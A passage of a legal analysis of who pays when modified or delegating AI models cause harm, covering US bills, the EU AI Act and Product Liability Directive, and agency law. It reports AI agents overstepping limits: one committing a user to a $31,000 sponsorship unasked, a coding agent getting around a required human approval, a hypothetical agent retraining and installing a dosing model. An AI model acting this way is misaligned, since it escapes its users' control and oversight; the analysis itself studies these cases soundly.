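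The patient in Case B would probably get no punitive damages under this theory, since preventing a dosing mistake does little to prevent a catastrophe. The claim would be stronger if the model had hidden the mistake from the clinic's staff, because a more capable model that deceives its operators could do far more damage.

### The Future of Life Institute's two model bills

A legislature could decide the question before judges do. *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), or the ARCH Act, is a template bill for US states that would designate the development, training and release of frontier models as abnormally dangerous. For less extreme harms, *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. The Future of Life Institute published both templates in July 2026. Both use a threshold of 10²⁶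 floating-point operations of training computation.

| | ARCH Act | Frontier AI Product Liability Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those that passed the computing threshold and also control a frontier model | Those that meet either condition |
| Harm required | At least 100 deaths or 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure | Any harm that state product liability law covers |
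| What the claimant must prove | The model caused the harm | The model was defective and caused the harm |
| After another firm changes the model | The first developer stays liable unless its part was too remote | The first developer stays liable unless it proves that a substantial alteration caused the harm |
| Other firms | Exempt from this Act but not from other law | Distributors and deployers share liability if their conduct was a proximate cause |

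Neither bill lets a developer use the model's autonomy as a defense, and both void contracts that would make a downstream firm reimburse the developer. Under the ARCH Act, a developer cannot avoid liability by showing that it was careful. It can still argue that its model did not cause the harm, that the harm was too small to qualify, or that its own contribution was only remote. For open weights, the bill makes developers liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophes within five years of release. The bill is unclear about whether these developers escape liability for everything else or whether the general rule, which has no such limits, still applies to them.

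The product liability bill does less to remove fault because it keeps the existing state tests for defects, including the negligence-like test for design. The bill directs courts to consider whether a person could realistically have stopped the system, how well the developer tested it and what safeguards it had. Developers would have to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years, and a court could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them. These record-keeping rules would deal with much of the secrecy problem without making careful developers pay for every accident.

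### Does the lab in Case B still pay?

One patient's injury is far below the ARCH Act's harm threshold. Suppose instead that the clinic's small model causes 150 deaths across many clinics within a year. The bill expressly covers developers of base models that others fine-tuned or distilled into new ones, so the lab apparently must pay. The software firm and the distilling firm are probably exempt, because neither is likely to have passed the computing threshold.

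But the lab would have two good arguments. First, deaths from separate events are added together only when they come from models that "a single frontier AI developer" developed or controlled. The distilling firm developed the small model and is probably not a frontier developer, so the 150 deaths may not count. Second, the bill excludes models that perform only one well-defined task in a constrained setting, and the clinic's model may only calculate doses. The clause on open weights supports holding the lab liable, since it covers any model derived from the released weights. If one event, such as a faulty update across a hospital network, killed more than 100 people, the lab would have a much weaker case and could owe the whole amount.

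The product liability bill has no minimum number of victims, so the patient could sue alone. A model that only calculates doses would also fall outside this bill. If the model also answers general medical questions, the bill probably applies, and the lab counts as a manufacturer because it developed the base model. The other two firms may count as manufacturers as well, because the bill doesn't require a firm that develops a frontier model to use a minimum amount of computing.

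The lab could then try to prove a substantial alteration by showing that another firm had changed the model's behaviour in a way the lab could not reasonably have foreseen, and that this change was the proximate cause of the injury. Routine fine-tuning does not qualify, nor does any modification that the lab should have known its release would enable. Because releasing open weights enables almost any modification, the exception may hardly ever apply to open models. By comparison, the AI LEAD Act would make a deployer liable if it substantially modified a system, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

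A lab that stays in the lawsuit can still win it. Suppose the software firm trained the model on a table that confused pounds with kilograms. The lab may still be a manufacturer, but it could argue that nothing it did was a proximate cause of the wrong dose. Now suppose the lab had trained the model to refuse dangerous doses, and the software firm's ordinary fine-tuning erased this training. The patient would then have a real claim against the lab, because the bill lists resistance to that kind of loss among the safeguards a court should consider.

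### Bills in Congress

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Stanciuc reports that the bill would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, adds that it would make it easier for third parties to sue, including people who, like the patient, have no contract with the developer.

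Trahan's announcement refers to harms that developers' own agents cause. That description fits the attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI had trained the agents and was running them. It fits Case B less well, because two other firms changed the model before the clinic used it. The definition of a developer's own agent could matter as much to the patient as the standard of liability.

The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, covers only hacking, so it would not help the patient. But *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the bill would apply to the operators of agents as well as their developers, and would impose both criminal and civil liability. The senators argue that liability would give companies more reason to combat attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's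 *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

According to Stanciuc, a developer would be liable under the senators' bill if it had not reasonably limited its models' ability to hack. This standard is much closer to negligence than to strict liability. If a lab released a model with safeguards and a security firm removed them, a court would have to decide whether safeguards that another firm could remove were reasonable limits. Under Trahan's approach, the lab's care would not matter, though the lab could still deny that the altered agent was its own.

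Hawley and Murphy have introduced their bill, while Trahan's is a discussion draft. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The Trump administration also talks about liability, but it prefers existing law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Although this suggests strict liability, a federal policy framework that The Fulcrum describes would protect developers when a third party misuses their tools. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill from February 2026, goes further in protecting developers. A frontier developer that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for critical harms unless it caused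 them intentionally or recklessly. This would shield it from the negligence claims it faces today.

### Open models and small firms

Strict liability would probably cost open-weight developers more than their competitors. A lab that sells access through its own servers can watch for dangerous uses, correct its model and charge customers for the risk, but a lab that publishes weights can do none of this once people have downloaded them. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out that open models also make it harder to decide which of several companies should pay. A lab might stop publishing its best models if it faced unlimited liability for other people's products.

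Supporters can reply that a lab should hesitate before releasing a model that could kill a hundred people, since nobody can withdraw it after release. The ARCH Act's computing threshold also excludes most small firms, and the bill exempts universities and sets the five-year period for open weights. It therefore threatens ordinary open-source work less than critics suggest. The product liability bill, however, has no computing minimum for firms that develop or control a frontier model, so a small firm that fine-tunes one could face a manufacturer's liability.

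The computing threshold can also miss developers of dangerous models, because distillation can give a small model some of a large model's abilities at a fraction of the cost. And when a US company modifies a Chinese model, as many now do, the ARCH Act may exempt the US company and leave victims to collect from a developer in China. Victims could still sue the US company for negligence, but they would then have to prove carelessness, which the Act was meant to make unnecessary.

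### Risks that somebody else added

Defenders of strict liability can argue that it is fair to make the lab pay for the software firm's mistake because the lab chose to release a model that others would change, while the patient had no choice. A lab that pays could also recover money from whoever made the mistake, but the ARCH Act provides for contribution only from other responsible frontier developers. If the software firm is exempt, the lab would have to rely on ordinary state law to recover anything from it, and could not require reimbursement by contract. The lab could raise the price of its model to cover these payments, but open weights are usually free.

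The same rule could make firms further down the chain less careful. Suppose the distilling firm could test its doses for $50,000, and the test would cut the chance of a $200 million disaster by one percentage point. The test would reduce expected losses by $2 million, but if the lab pays for every disaster, the distilling firm saves $50,000 by skipping it.

The ARCH Act preserves negligence claims, so victims could still sue the distilling firm for skipping such a cheap test, but they would have little reason to spend money proving its carelessness if a rich lab already owed them full compensation. The product liability bill handles this better because it makes distributors and deployers share liability when their conduct was a proximate cause. It also directs courts to consider what each firm knew about the model and how the firm contributed to the defect. The distilling firm would then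 have a reason to run the test, though the patient might face a longer lawsuit with more defendants.

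## The view that responsibility moves to whoever modifies or deploys the system

If the distilling firm had to pay for the disasters its small model caused, it would have good reason to spend $50,000 on the test. Supporters of moving liability down the chain think it would give most modifiers and deployers a similar reason to take precautions. Modifiers and deployers also usually know things the original developer doesn't. A modifier chooses the new training data and the model's new purpose, and a deployer knows the patients, the staff and the other equipment in the room.

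Alibaba also could not test every model derived from Qwen. Roughly 200 new derivatives appear each day, so spending $2,000 to test each one would cost about $146 million a year, and Alibaba's testers would have to guess what each model was for. A modifier has one model to test and already knows its purpose.

The argument is strongest when whoever modifies the system introduces the danger, as with the software firm's table that confused pounds with kilograms. It is weaker when the fault was in the model from the start, because the software firm cannot see how the lab trained the model. A law that follows this view therefore has to specify how much a firm must change the system before the firm becomes responsible.

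### Becoming a provider under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is a safety regulation that imposes duties and fines but does not give an injured person a claim for compensation. Most of the duties fall on the "provider", the firm that develops an AI system and markets it under its own name. The duties are heaviest for "high-risk" systems, which include hiring tools and many medical devices. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, such as accuracy, documentation and human oversight.

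Article 25 of the AI Act sets out when another firm takes over as provider. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), an issue paper for a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes two main ways this can happen. The firm can substantially modify a system that is already high-risk, or it can give an ordinary system a new purpose that is high-risk. In one of Schnurr's examples, a company licenses a general chatbot and builds a tool on it that ranks job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because of the tool's purpose, even though it changes nothing inside the chatbot.

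A modification is substantial if the original firm did not foresee it in its conformity assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the purpose the firm assessed. The new provider must then complete its own assessment, and the original firm stops being the provider of that system. The original firm must still supply information and technical access, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

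Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, postpones these high-risk duties. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The dosing model in Case B probably falls under the later date. Mayer Brown mentions no change to the handover rule.

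### The threshold for fine-tuned models

Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, such as documenting the model for firms that build on it. As Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out, the Act does not settle who must comply after somebody fine-tunes such a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) try to fill the gap. On the Commission's reading, a modifier becomes the provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, its capabilities or its "systemic risk", meaning the large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models. As an indicator, the Commission compares amounts of computation:

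C(modification) > ⅓ × C(original)

where C is the number of floating-point operations used in training. If the lab in Case B used 6 × 10²⁴ operations, the software firm would become a provider above 2 × 10²⁴. A small fine-tune might use 10²⁰, which is one twenty-thousandth of that.

If a modifier cannot learn or estimate how much compute went into training the original model, its threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. If the lab's model had no systemic risk and the lab kept its figure secret, the software firm's threshold would fall from 2 × 10²⁴ to about 3.3 × 10²², a sixtieth of the original level, and the firm could become a provider after a much smaller modification.

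According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and even then they generally have to document only their own changes. A modifier that passes the threshold with a systemic-risk model also has the heavier duties for such models. The guidelines are not binding and expressly do not apply to liability law, so the software firm could not defend itself against the patient by arguing that its modification used little computation.

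### The revised Product Liability Directive

The patient's claim for compensation would depend on the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive. As corrected in May 2026, it covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. It makes manufacturers, including software developers, strictly liable for defective products. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant still has to prove the defect and causation, though disclosure rules and presumptions provide some help.

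Only human beings can claim under the Directive, and they cannot claim for damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. The Directive therefore covers the patient in Case B and anyone the pump injures in Case C, but probably not the owners of the stock in Case A.

The maker of the finished product is liable even if the defect came from a component, as long as it built the component in or agreed to its inclusion. The component's maker is liable as well. A third firm counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service.

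Whether a modification is substantial depends first on product safety rules, so the AI Act's definition may eventually decide some compensation claims. Where those rules set no threshold, a change is substantial only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or increases the risk. A modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect was in a part the modification did not affect. This defence works better for a machine with a new motor than for a fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning may change the model's behaviour on subjects the new data did not cover.

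The original manufacturer can defend itself by proving that the defect probably arose after it marketed the product. It loses this defence if the defect came from software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within its control. Control includes being able to supply updates, so a lab that runs a model on its own servers stays responsible for longer than a firm that sells a finished copy and never updates it. Courts must also consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after sale.

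Control also includes authorising somebody else's modification, which could be a serious problem for open-weight labs because their licences usually let anyone change the model. On a literal reading, the lab has authorised every change and cannot use the defence for any of them. A court might instead require consent to the particular change, because otherwise the lab would be liable for mistakes it had no chance to discover.

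Liability under the Directive is joint and several, and an outsider's contribution to the harm does not reduce what a liable firm owes the patient. The modifier therefore often becomes an additional defendant, without the original developer being released.

The right to claim normally expires ten years after a product reaches the market, but a substantial modification restarts the ten years from the modified product's release. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) adds that a substantial modification or update may bring an older product under the new rules.

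### Open-source models

The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. According to the recitals in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, this is to avoid harming innovation and research. The exclusion probably covers a hobbyist who merges two models and posts the result. It is less likely to cover a company, because the Directive treats free supply as commercial if it happens in the course of business. A lab that gives away weights to attract customers for its paid services would have trouble using the exclusion.

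If a company builds the hobbyist's model into a medical product, the company, not the hobbyist, is liable for the model's defects. In this case the Directive does move the whole loss to the first commercial firm that relied on the free software.

The AI Act's open-source exemption instead depends on the licence, on whether the developer makes money from the model, and on whether the weights and other details are public. The European Commission considers a licence too restrictive if it limits the model to research or requires companies with many users to ask permission. The exemption removes some documentation duties, but not for models with systemic risk. A commercial lab could therefore qualify for the AI Act's exemption and still owe the patient compensation.

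### Different laws in different countries

Until a country passes a law implementing the Directive, a patient there generally cannot enforce it against a private company. The law firm Covington (2025), in a count updated on 17 August 2026, found that Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted their laws and eight other countries had published bills. In June 2026, Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found no significant progress in 13 of the 27 member states, including France and Spain.

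The national versions also differ on a defence that could matter a great deal for AI. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but countries may drop this defence. Finland's draft leaves it out, while the German, Dutch and Swedish drafts keep it. If a model developed a dangerous behaviour that no known test could have found, a patient could win against its manufacturer in Finland but lose in Germany.

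In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made carelessness easier to prove in claims under national law. In 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. A patient who accuses the clinic of using a sound model carelessly must therefore rely on existing national fault rules.

### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would create a federal claim against AI developers for careless design, careless failure to warn, breaking a promise about the product, or a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous. Only the last of these is strict liability. Under the bill, anyone who substantially modifies an AI system counts as a developer, as does anyone who designs, codes, produces or owns one. The bill's definition of design includes the choice of training data and any unexpected behaviours.

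A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system, or if its intentional misuse of the system was the proximate cause of the harm. The modification would have to be deliberate, alter the system's purpose, function or design, and be something the developer had neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. A change that only reduces risk would not count, so the clinic could add a maximum-dose check without becoming a developer.

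A deployer that had done neither could ask the court to dismiss it from the case. The court would have to do so if the developer was a party, was within the court's jurisdiction and could pay a likely judgment. But if the developer was insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, the deployer could have to pay whatever the developer would have owed. It could then seek reimbursement from the developer, but it would recover little from an insolvent one. An American clinic that used a foreign model would therefore have good reason to check where the developer holds its assets.

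The bill is less clear about shared fault. Each firm may be "jointly and severally liable", but only for "the portion of harm" that its own conduct caused, which sounds more like several liability. Suppose the software firm caused 70% of a $1,000,000 loss and the clinic caused 30%. A judge could read the bill as letting the patient collect the full $1,000,000 from either one, or only $700,000 from the software firm and $300,000 from the clinic.

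The bill would also apply to lawsuits over harm that occurred before its enactment, which could raise a due process problem, according to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). BillTrack50's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) shows that the bill had not left committee by June 2026. It faces the same January deadline as the other bills in Congress.

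### Who pays in Case B

Suppose that the patient's overdose came from the software firm's faulty table, that all the firms can pay, and that the clinic used the small model as instructed.

| | EU Product Liability Directive | AI LEAD Act, if enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | Probably not liable | Probably not liable |
| Software firm | Uncertain | Liable if its faulty data was a proximate cause |
| Distilling firm | Liable as the manufacturer | Liable if its model was defective when supplied |
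| Clinic | Liable only if it counts as a manufacturer | Dismissed |

Under the Directive, the distilling firm may have to pay for the software firm's mistake. The patient may be unable to treat the fine-tuned model as a component, because a component must be integrated into a product or connected to it, and the small model contains none of the software firm's weights. If the clinic had used the fine-tuned model directly, the software firm would be its manufacturer and would almost certainly be liable. The distilling firm could still try to recover the money from the software firm under their contract.

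The Directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who "has a product designed or manufactured". A private clinic that commissioned the small model for its own use might therefore be liable even though its staff wrote no code, whereas a clinic that bought a finished product would not be.

The American bill refers to "the developer" as if there were only one. If the distilling firm were bankrupt but the software firm were solvent and in court, the clinic would ask for dismissal because a developer could pay. The patient would answer that the developer of the model in the clinic could not pay. The bill does not settle which of them is right.

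### A small change that removes a safeguard

Now suppose the software firm's table was correct, but its fine-tuning, which used a few thousand examples and very little computation, accidentally erased the lab's training to refuse dangerous doses. Lawyers writing for Technology's Legal Edge report having seen fine-tuning quickly change what open-weight models can do, even with fairly small datasets. The Commission's computation threshold would not cover such a change. Its broader test might, though the software firm could argue that it had removed a refusal without adding a capability.

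The amount of computation used in a modification matters less for high-risk systems. Schnurr lists changes to filters, guardrails and safety thresholds among the modifications that may affect compliance. A clinic that switched off a refusal filter in a dosing system could become the system's provider without doing any training.

Losing the refusals plainly increases the risk, but under the Directive's fallback test a change is substantial only if the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee it. If the lab's assessment warned that fine-tuning could erase refusals, it would be harder to treat the software firm as a substantial modifier. The test is therefore badly designed, because a lab would have a better argument that responsibility had moved if it had never considered the danger. The software firm might still be liable as the developer of its own product.

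The AI LEAD Act partly avoids this, because its test is what the developer should reasonably have anticipated. Developers know that fine-tuning can weaken safeguards, and the lab's licence permitted fine-tuning, so this change would probably not be a substantial modification. In that case, the lab could not use the bill's exemption for harm "solely caused" by a substantial modification. The patient would still have to prove that the lab's model was defective when the lab released it, perhaps because its safeguards were too easy to erase.

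### A change that no person chose

Suppose instead that the clinic runs an administrative agent from another company and tells it to reduce false alarms. The agent retrains the dosing model on the clinic's records and installs the new version, which gives a patient an overdose.

The American bill requires a "deliberate change" by a deployer, and nobody at the clinic decided to change the model. The clinic would argue that it had modified nothing, and the distilling firm would argue that it had supplied a safe model. If a court accepted both arguments, the patient would have no strict liability claim against either over the dosing model and would have to prove that somebody was careless. The court could avoid this by treating the agent's decision as the clinic's own, as Gervais and Nay recommend.

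Under the Directive, the change need not be deliberate, but a person or company must have made it. A court could reasonably find that the clinic modified the model through its agent, as it could have with any other software. If retraining was a built-in feature of the distilling firm's product, the change was probably within that firm's control and the firm would remain liable.

Schnurr thinks that Article 25 of the AI Act is poorly suited to agents that enter high-risk work on their own, and that regulators may need to issue guidance on who is responsible. He also describes a hospital where one company's system gives each surgical patient a risk score, and another company's system uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm after the operation. The first company updates its system to be more accurate for elderly patients, as its original assessment allowed. The scores now mean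 something slightly different, so the alarm system may get worse although nobody has changed it. The update is easy to find, but it is probably not a substantial modification, so no firm takes over as provider. The Directive might still help an injured patient, because courts must consider the foreseeable effects of products that people use together.

### Can large developers shed responsibility?

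Critics of this view fear that large developers will use the handover rules to push responsibility onto smaller firms. The AI Act gives them some ways to do so. Under draft Commission guidance that Mayer Brown describes, if a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and doesn't rule out high-risk uses, it counts as intending those uses. A developer can avoid this by writing "not for medical use" in its documentation. Schnurr adds that a provider can choose how broad to make its initial assessment, which affects who must pay for a new assessment after a change.

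Defenders of this view can reply that these choices affect regulatory duties much more than compensation. Under the Directive, a contract cannot limit what a firm owes the injured person. Courts also consider every reasonably foreseeable use, so a statement in the documentation may not protect a lab if doctors can be expected to use its model. The AI LEAD Act would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability, and its exemption would not protect a lab whose own design had contributed to the harm.

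Raising the threshold for transferring responsibility would give modifiers less reason to test their work. But Schnurr warns that if every small change made the modifier responsible, firms might stop improving their systems to avoid new compliance duties. He suggests exempting routine updates but checking periodically whether many small ones have added up to a substantial modification.

The defenders' reply works when the lab contributed to the defect and can pay, but it does not help a patient whose injury came entirely from a modifier that has since gone bankrupt. The AI LEAD Act might make the clinic pay in the modifier's place. The Directive allows but does not require member states to set up compensation schemes for such victims, so in many countries the patient could have a valid claim and collect nothing.

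## The view that the person who sets an agent to work answers for its subagents

Employment law has long dealt with wrongdoers who cannot pay. A delivery driver seldom has enough money to compensate someone for a serious injury, so the victim sues the employer, who is vicariously liable. Some scholars would extend this reasoning to AI agents. Whoever sets an agent to work would pay for any harm done by it or by the subagents it brings in. In Case A, the warehouse operator would have to compensate its customers for the ruined stock, even though nobody at the warehouse had heard of firms Y and Z.

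### How the law treats human subagents

In agency law, a principal gives an agent a job, and the agent agrees to do it on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Suppose the warehouse operator hires a logistics company to manage its stock, and the company passes the night shift to a smaller firm. The smaller firm is a subagent if the company had agreed to do that work and stays responsible to the operator for it. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of US law, defines a subagent this way.

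An agent normally may not hand its job to someone else, but *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) sets out the Restatement's two exceptions. An agent may appoint a subagent if it reasonably believes, from something the principal said or did, that the principal consents. It may also appoint one in an emergency, when it cannot reach the principal and must act to protect the principal's interests.

An agent that appoints a subagent answers to the principal for the subagent's work. If an operator hires a logistics company, which hires another firm for the night shift, and that firm wrecks the stock, the operator can claim against the logistics company and need not pursue a firm it never dealt with. But if the company only recruited night-shift workers on the operator's behalf, as a manager recruits staff for an employer, those workers are the operator's own agents. The company is then responsible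 only for its own mistakes, such as choosing them carelessly.

An outsider, such as a customer who owns some of the stock, can claim against the principal on four main grounds.

| Ground | When the principal must pay | Difficulty with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised conduct | The principal authorised the wrongful conduct or approved it afterwards | Instructions to AI agents are often very broad |
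| Careless selection or supervision | The principal's carelessness in choosing, training or controlling the agent caused the harm | The principal may not know which subagents took part |
| Employment | An employee caused the harm in the course of the job | Courts ask whether the employee meant to serve the employer |
| Apparent authority | The agent wronged someone who reasonably believed, because of the principal's words or conduct, that it had authority | Many victims never deal with the agent |

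The employment ground is the most useful to a victim, because the employer can be liable without having authorised the conduct. It normally excludes independent contractors, so the victim normally has to show that the agent was an employee. Under the Restatement's test, an agent is an employee if the principal controls, or has the right to control, how the agent does the work.

### A computer program is not an agent in law

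None of these rules applies directly to the AI agents in Case A. The Restatement's commentary says that a program cannot be a principal or an agent, and that "at present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kolt notes that "at present" leaves room for change, and that the commentary cites only one article in support. But a legal agent must also consent to the relationship and owe the principal loyalty, and Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Operational Agency* that an AI system can do neither.

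If the agents are only tools, the operator is liable for using them carelessly, as it would be with a forklift, but owes nothing if it was careful. Under the employment analogy, even a careful operator would have to pay. A court that adopted the analogy would therefore change who bears the loss, and would need a reason beyond the fact that engineers call these programs "agents".

The firms themselves are legal persons, so one of them could be an agent in the full sense. If X had contracted to run the warehouse on the operator's behalf and used its AI to do so, the ordinary rules might apply to X and to Y and Z as its subagents. A standard software subscription probably doesn't create that relationship.

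An operator can also be liable for an employee's carelessness, without any analogy between AI agents and employees. The English legal statement on AI harms rejects vicarious liability for the AI itself, but according to the Solicitors Journal it accepts that an employer may be liable for an employee's use of AI at work. If a warehouse manager carelessly gave X's agent the wrong storage temperature, the operator would be liable for the manager's mistake.

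### How far scholars take the analogy

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin defend a version that is fairly strict on users. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), which Kolt cites, they argue that courts can judge an AI agent's conduct by objective standards or ascribe intentions to it, and that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. If the operator would have been liable for a human stock manager's mistake, it could not escape liability by giving the job to software. By the same reasoning, X could not lower its own duty by passing the work to Y's subagent.

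Gabison and Xian put more weight on the principal's own carelessness. Choosing X's agent without checking whether it suited the job could be negligent selection. When X's agent then chooses Y's, they think the claim is more likely to be negligent supervision, because the operator's mistake would be letting an agent recruit others without limits or monitoring. They also discuss vicarious liability, but they assume the principal has enough control to trigger it, which is the main point in dispute in Case A.

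Kolt uses agency law to understand the problems of AI agents but does not argue that courts should apply it directly. He warns that a rule based on control could reward a firm for controlling its agent less. He would instead look at which firms could have prevented the harm and which have the resources to put it right. He also suggests a rule, modelled on negligent selection and supervision, for the firms that design, deploy and supervise agents. Under this rule, both X and the operator could be liable in Case A. The Restatement limits such claims to foreseeable harm, and Kolt is unsure whether that limit suits AI agents.

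Mukherjee and Chang reject the agency analogy and propose that a court organise the evidence as a graph. The points would be people, companies and AI agents, and an arrow would show each influence of one on another. The court would then weight each arrow as heavy, moderate or light, based on what goals the system was built to pursue, what harm it could predict and how good its safeguards were.

In the main example, a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends, and CreatorBot starts several ScraperBots, which copy protected material. The user bears little responsibility if the request was innocent, but a heavy share if they told CreatorBot to bypass a competitor's access restrictions. The developer also bears a heavy share if its own tests had shown the danger and its safeguards were weak. Letting CreatorBot start subagents without telling the user or asking for approval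 counts against the developer too, if a more cautious design was feasible.

This would help the operator in Case A if X's product never revealed that it had called Y. It would not give the court a formula for dividing the loss, because two heavy arrows do not imply equal shares. The example is also simpler than Case A because it has only one developer. In Case A, three firms made design choices, and the harm came from the combination.

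### Employee or independent contractor?

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, compares a user who sets only the goal and lets the agent decide how to achieve it to someone who hires an independent contractor. If the agent picks a harmful method, Yao would generally hold the developer or deployer that gave it such broad powers liable, unless the user controlled or knowingly approved the method.

Yao takes one example from a *New York Times* report of March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman said he could not pay, and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao thinks a general request for meetings should not authorise a commitment of that size, and that the agent should have asked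 Heyneman first. Yao adds that Heyneman would share the blame if he had knowingly given the agent unlimited power to sign contracts.

On this approach, an operator that told X's agent only to cut storage costs would have a good defence. X would have more difficulty defending itself, because it built an agent that could bring in outsiders. But if the operator also set the agent's permissions, it would be partly responsible for how broad the agent's powers were.

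Yao would release the user from liability if the agent abandoned the user's goal, and would instead make the developer strictly liable for a design that let the agent drift. Employers are likewise not vicariously liable for a "frolic", when an employee leaves the job to pursue something of their own. To decide whether the agent had abandoned the goal, a court would check the logs for a chain of steps connecting that goal to the harmful act. If Z's agent switched off the cooling to save electricity, it was still trying to cut costs, but if it diverted the power to mine cryptocurrency, it had probably replaced the operator's goal with another.

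Both comparisons better explain why the user should not be liable than why the developer should be. A human contractor is liable for their own carelessness, and so is an employee on a frolic, meaning one who has left their work to pursue their own ends. An AI agent cannot be liable, so Yao has to hold the developer liable instead, and the argument for that comes from product liability rather than employment law.

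The contractor comparison also has a weakness in Case A. Under the Restatement's test, a right to control counts even if it is never used. An operator that can block outside agents, limit spending and stop a job therefore has some control over how X's agent works, even if it never changes a setting. X controls other things, such as the agent's training and the list of subagents it can reach, so the operator and X each look partly like an employer.

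The English Court of Appeal considered a similar problem with human workers in *Viasystems v. Thermal Transfer* (2005). A contractor installing air conditioning in a factory subcontracted the ducting to a second firm, which took on workers from a third. One of them crawled through a duct, damaged the sprinkler system and flooded the factory. The court held the second and third firms vicariously liable in equal shares, because both had been entitled to control him. By analogy, the operator and X could share liability for X's agent. The argument is weaker for Z's agent, because the operator had no practical way to direct it.

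### Whether the operator allowed delegation

Permission to delegate would matter a great deal between the operator and X, but less to the customers.

Suppose that the operator switched on a setting that let X's agent use outside agents, and that courts applied the rules on human subagents to the three firms. The customers could collect their $1,000,000 from the operator, which could claim it from X. X could then claim from Y for the faults of both Y and Z, because Y's subagent brought in Z's agent. If fault is again split 50%, 30% and 20% among X, Y and Z, and Z is bankrupt, X and Y would each pay $500,000, rather than the $625,000 and $375,000 they pay in a state that spreads Z's share between them. The subagent rule puts the cost of Z's bankruptcy on Y, which dealt with Z, so Y has a reason to check whom its subagent hires.

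Contracts could change this result. If X's terms limit its liability to a year's subscription fees, the operator may have to bear most of the loss. X might also argue that Y was never its subagent. If X's agent opened an account with Y in the operator's name, Y may have been working directly for the operator, and X would answer only for choosing Y carelessly.

If the operator never mentioned delegation, whether it consented to subagents would depend on what it knew about the product. A firm that buys an agent advertised as finding specialists for each task has probably agreed to them, but a firm that buys a stock-counting program has not.

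If the operator had instead forbidden outside agents, it would have a stronger claim against X, but it might still be liable to the customers. In *Ricketts v. Thomas Tilling* (1915), a London bus driver let his conductor drive, and the bus injured someone. The English Court of Appeal held that the bus company could be liable for the driver's own carelessness in handing over the wheel. If a court treated X's agent like an employee, it could treat the unauthorised handover to Y as the agent's own mistake on the job, and the ban would not protect the operator. Apparent authority would add little, because the customers never dealt with any of the agents.

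The emergency exception could cause problems with AI agents, which may treat any absent human as a reason to go ahead. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes a coding agent that had fixed a bug and needed the head of engineering to approve the change. He was off work in another time zone, so the agent found a way around the approval. Under the Restatement, the exception applies only if the agent cannot reach its principal and needs to act to protect the principal's interests. A court that applied the exception to AI would have to enforce the second condition strictly, or an agent could gain new powers whenever its user was unavailable.

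### No wages, assets or intentions

Critics object that an AI agent lacks most of what makes someone an employee. It earns no wages, owns nothing and has no intentions that a court can recognise.

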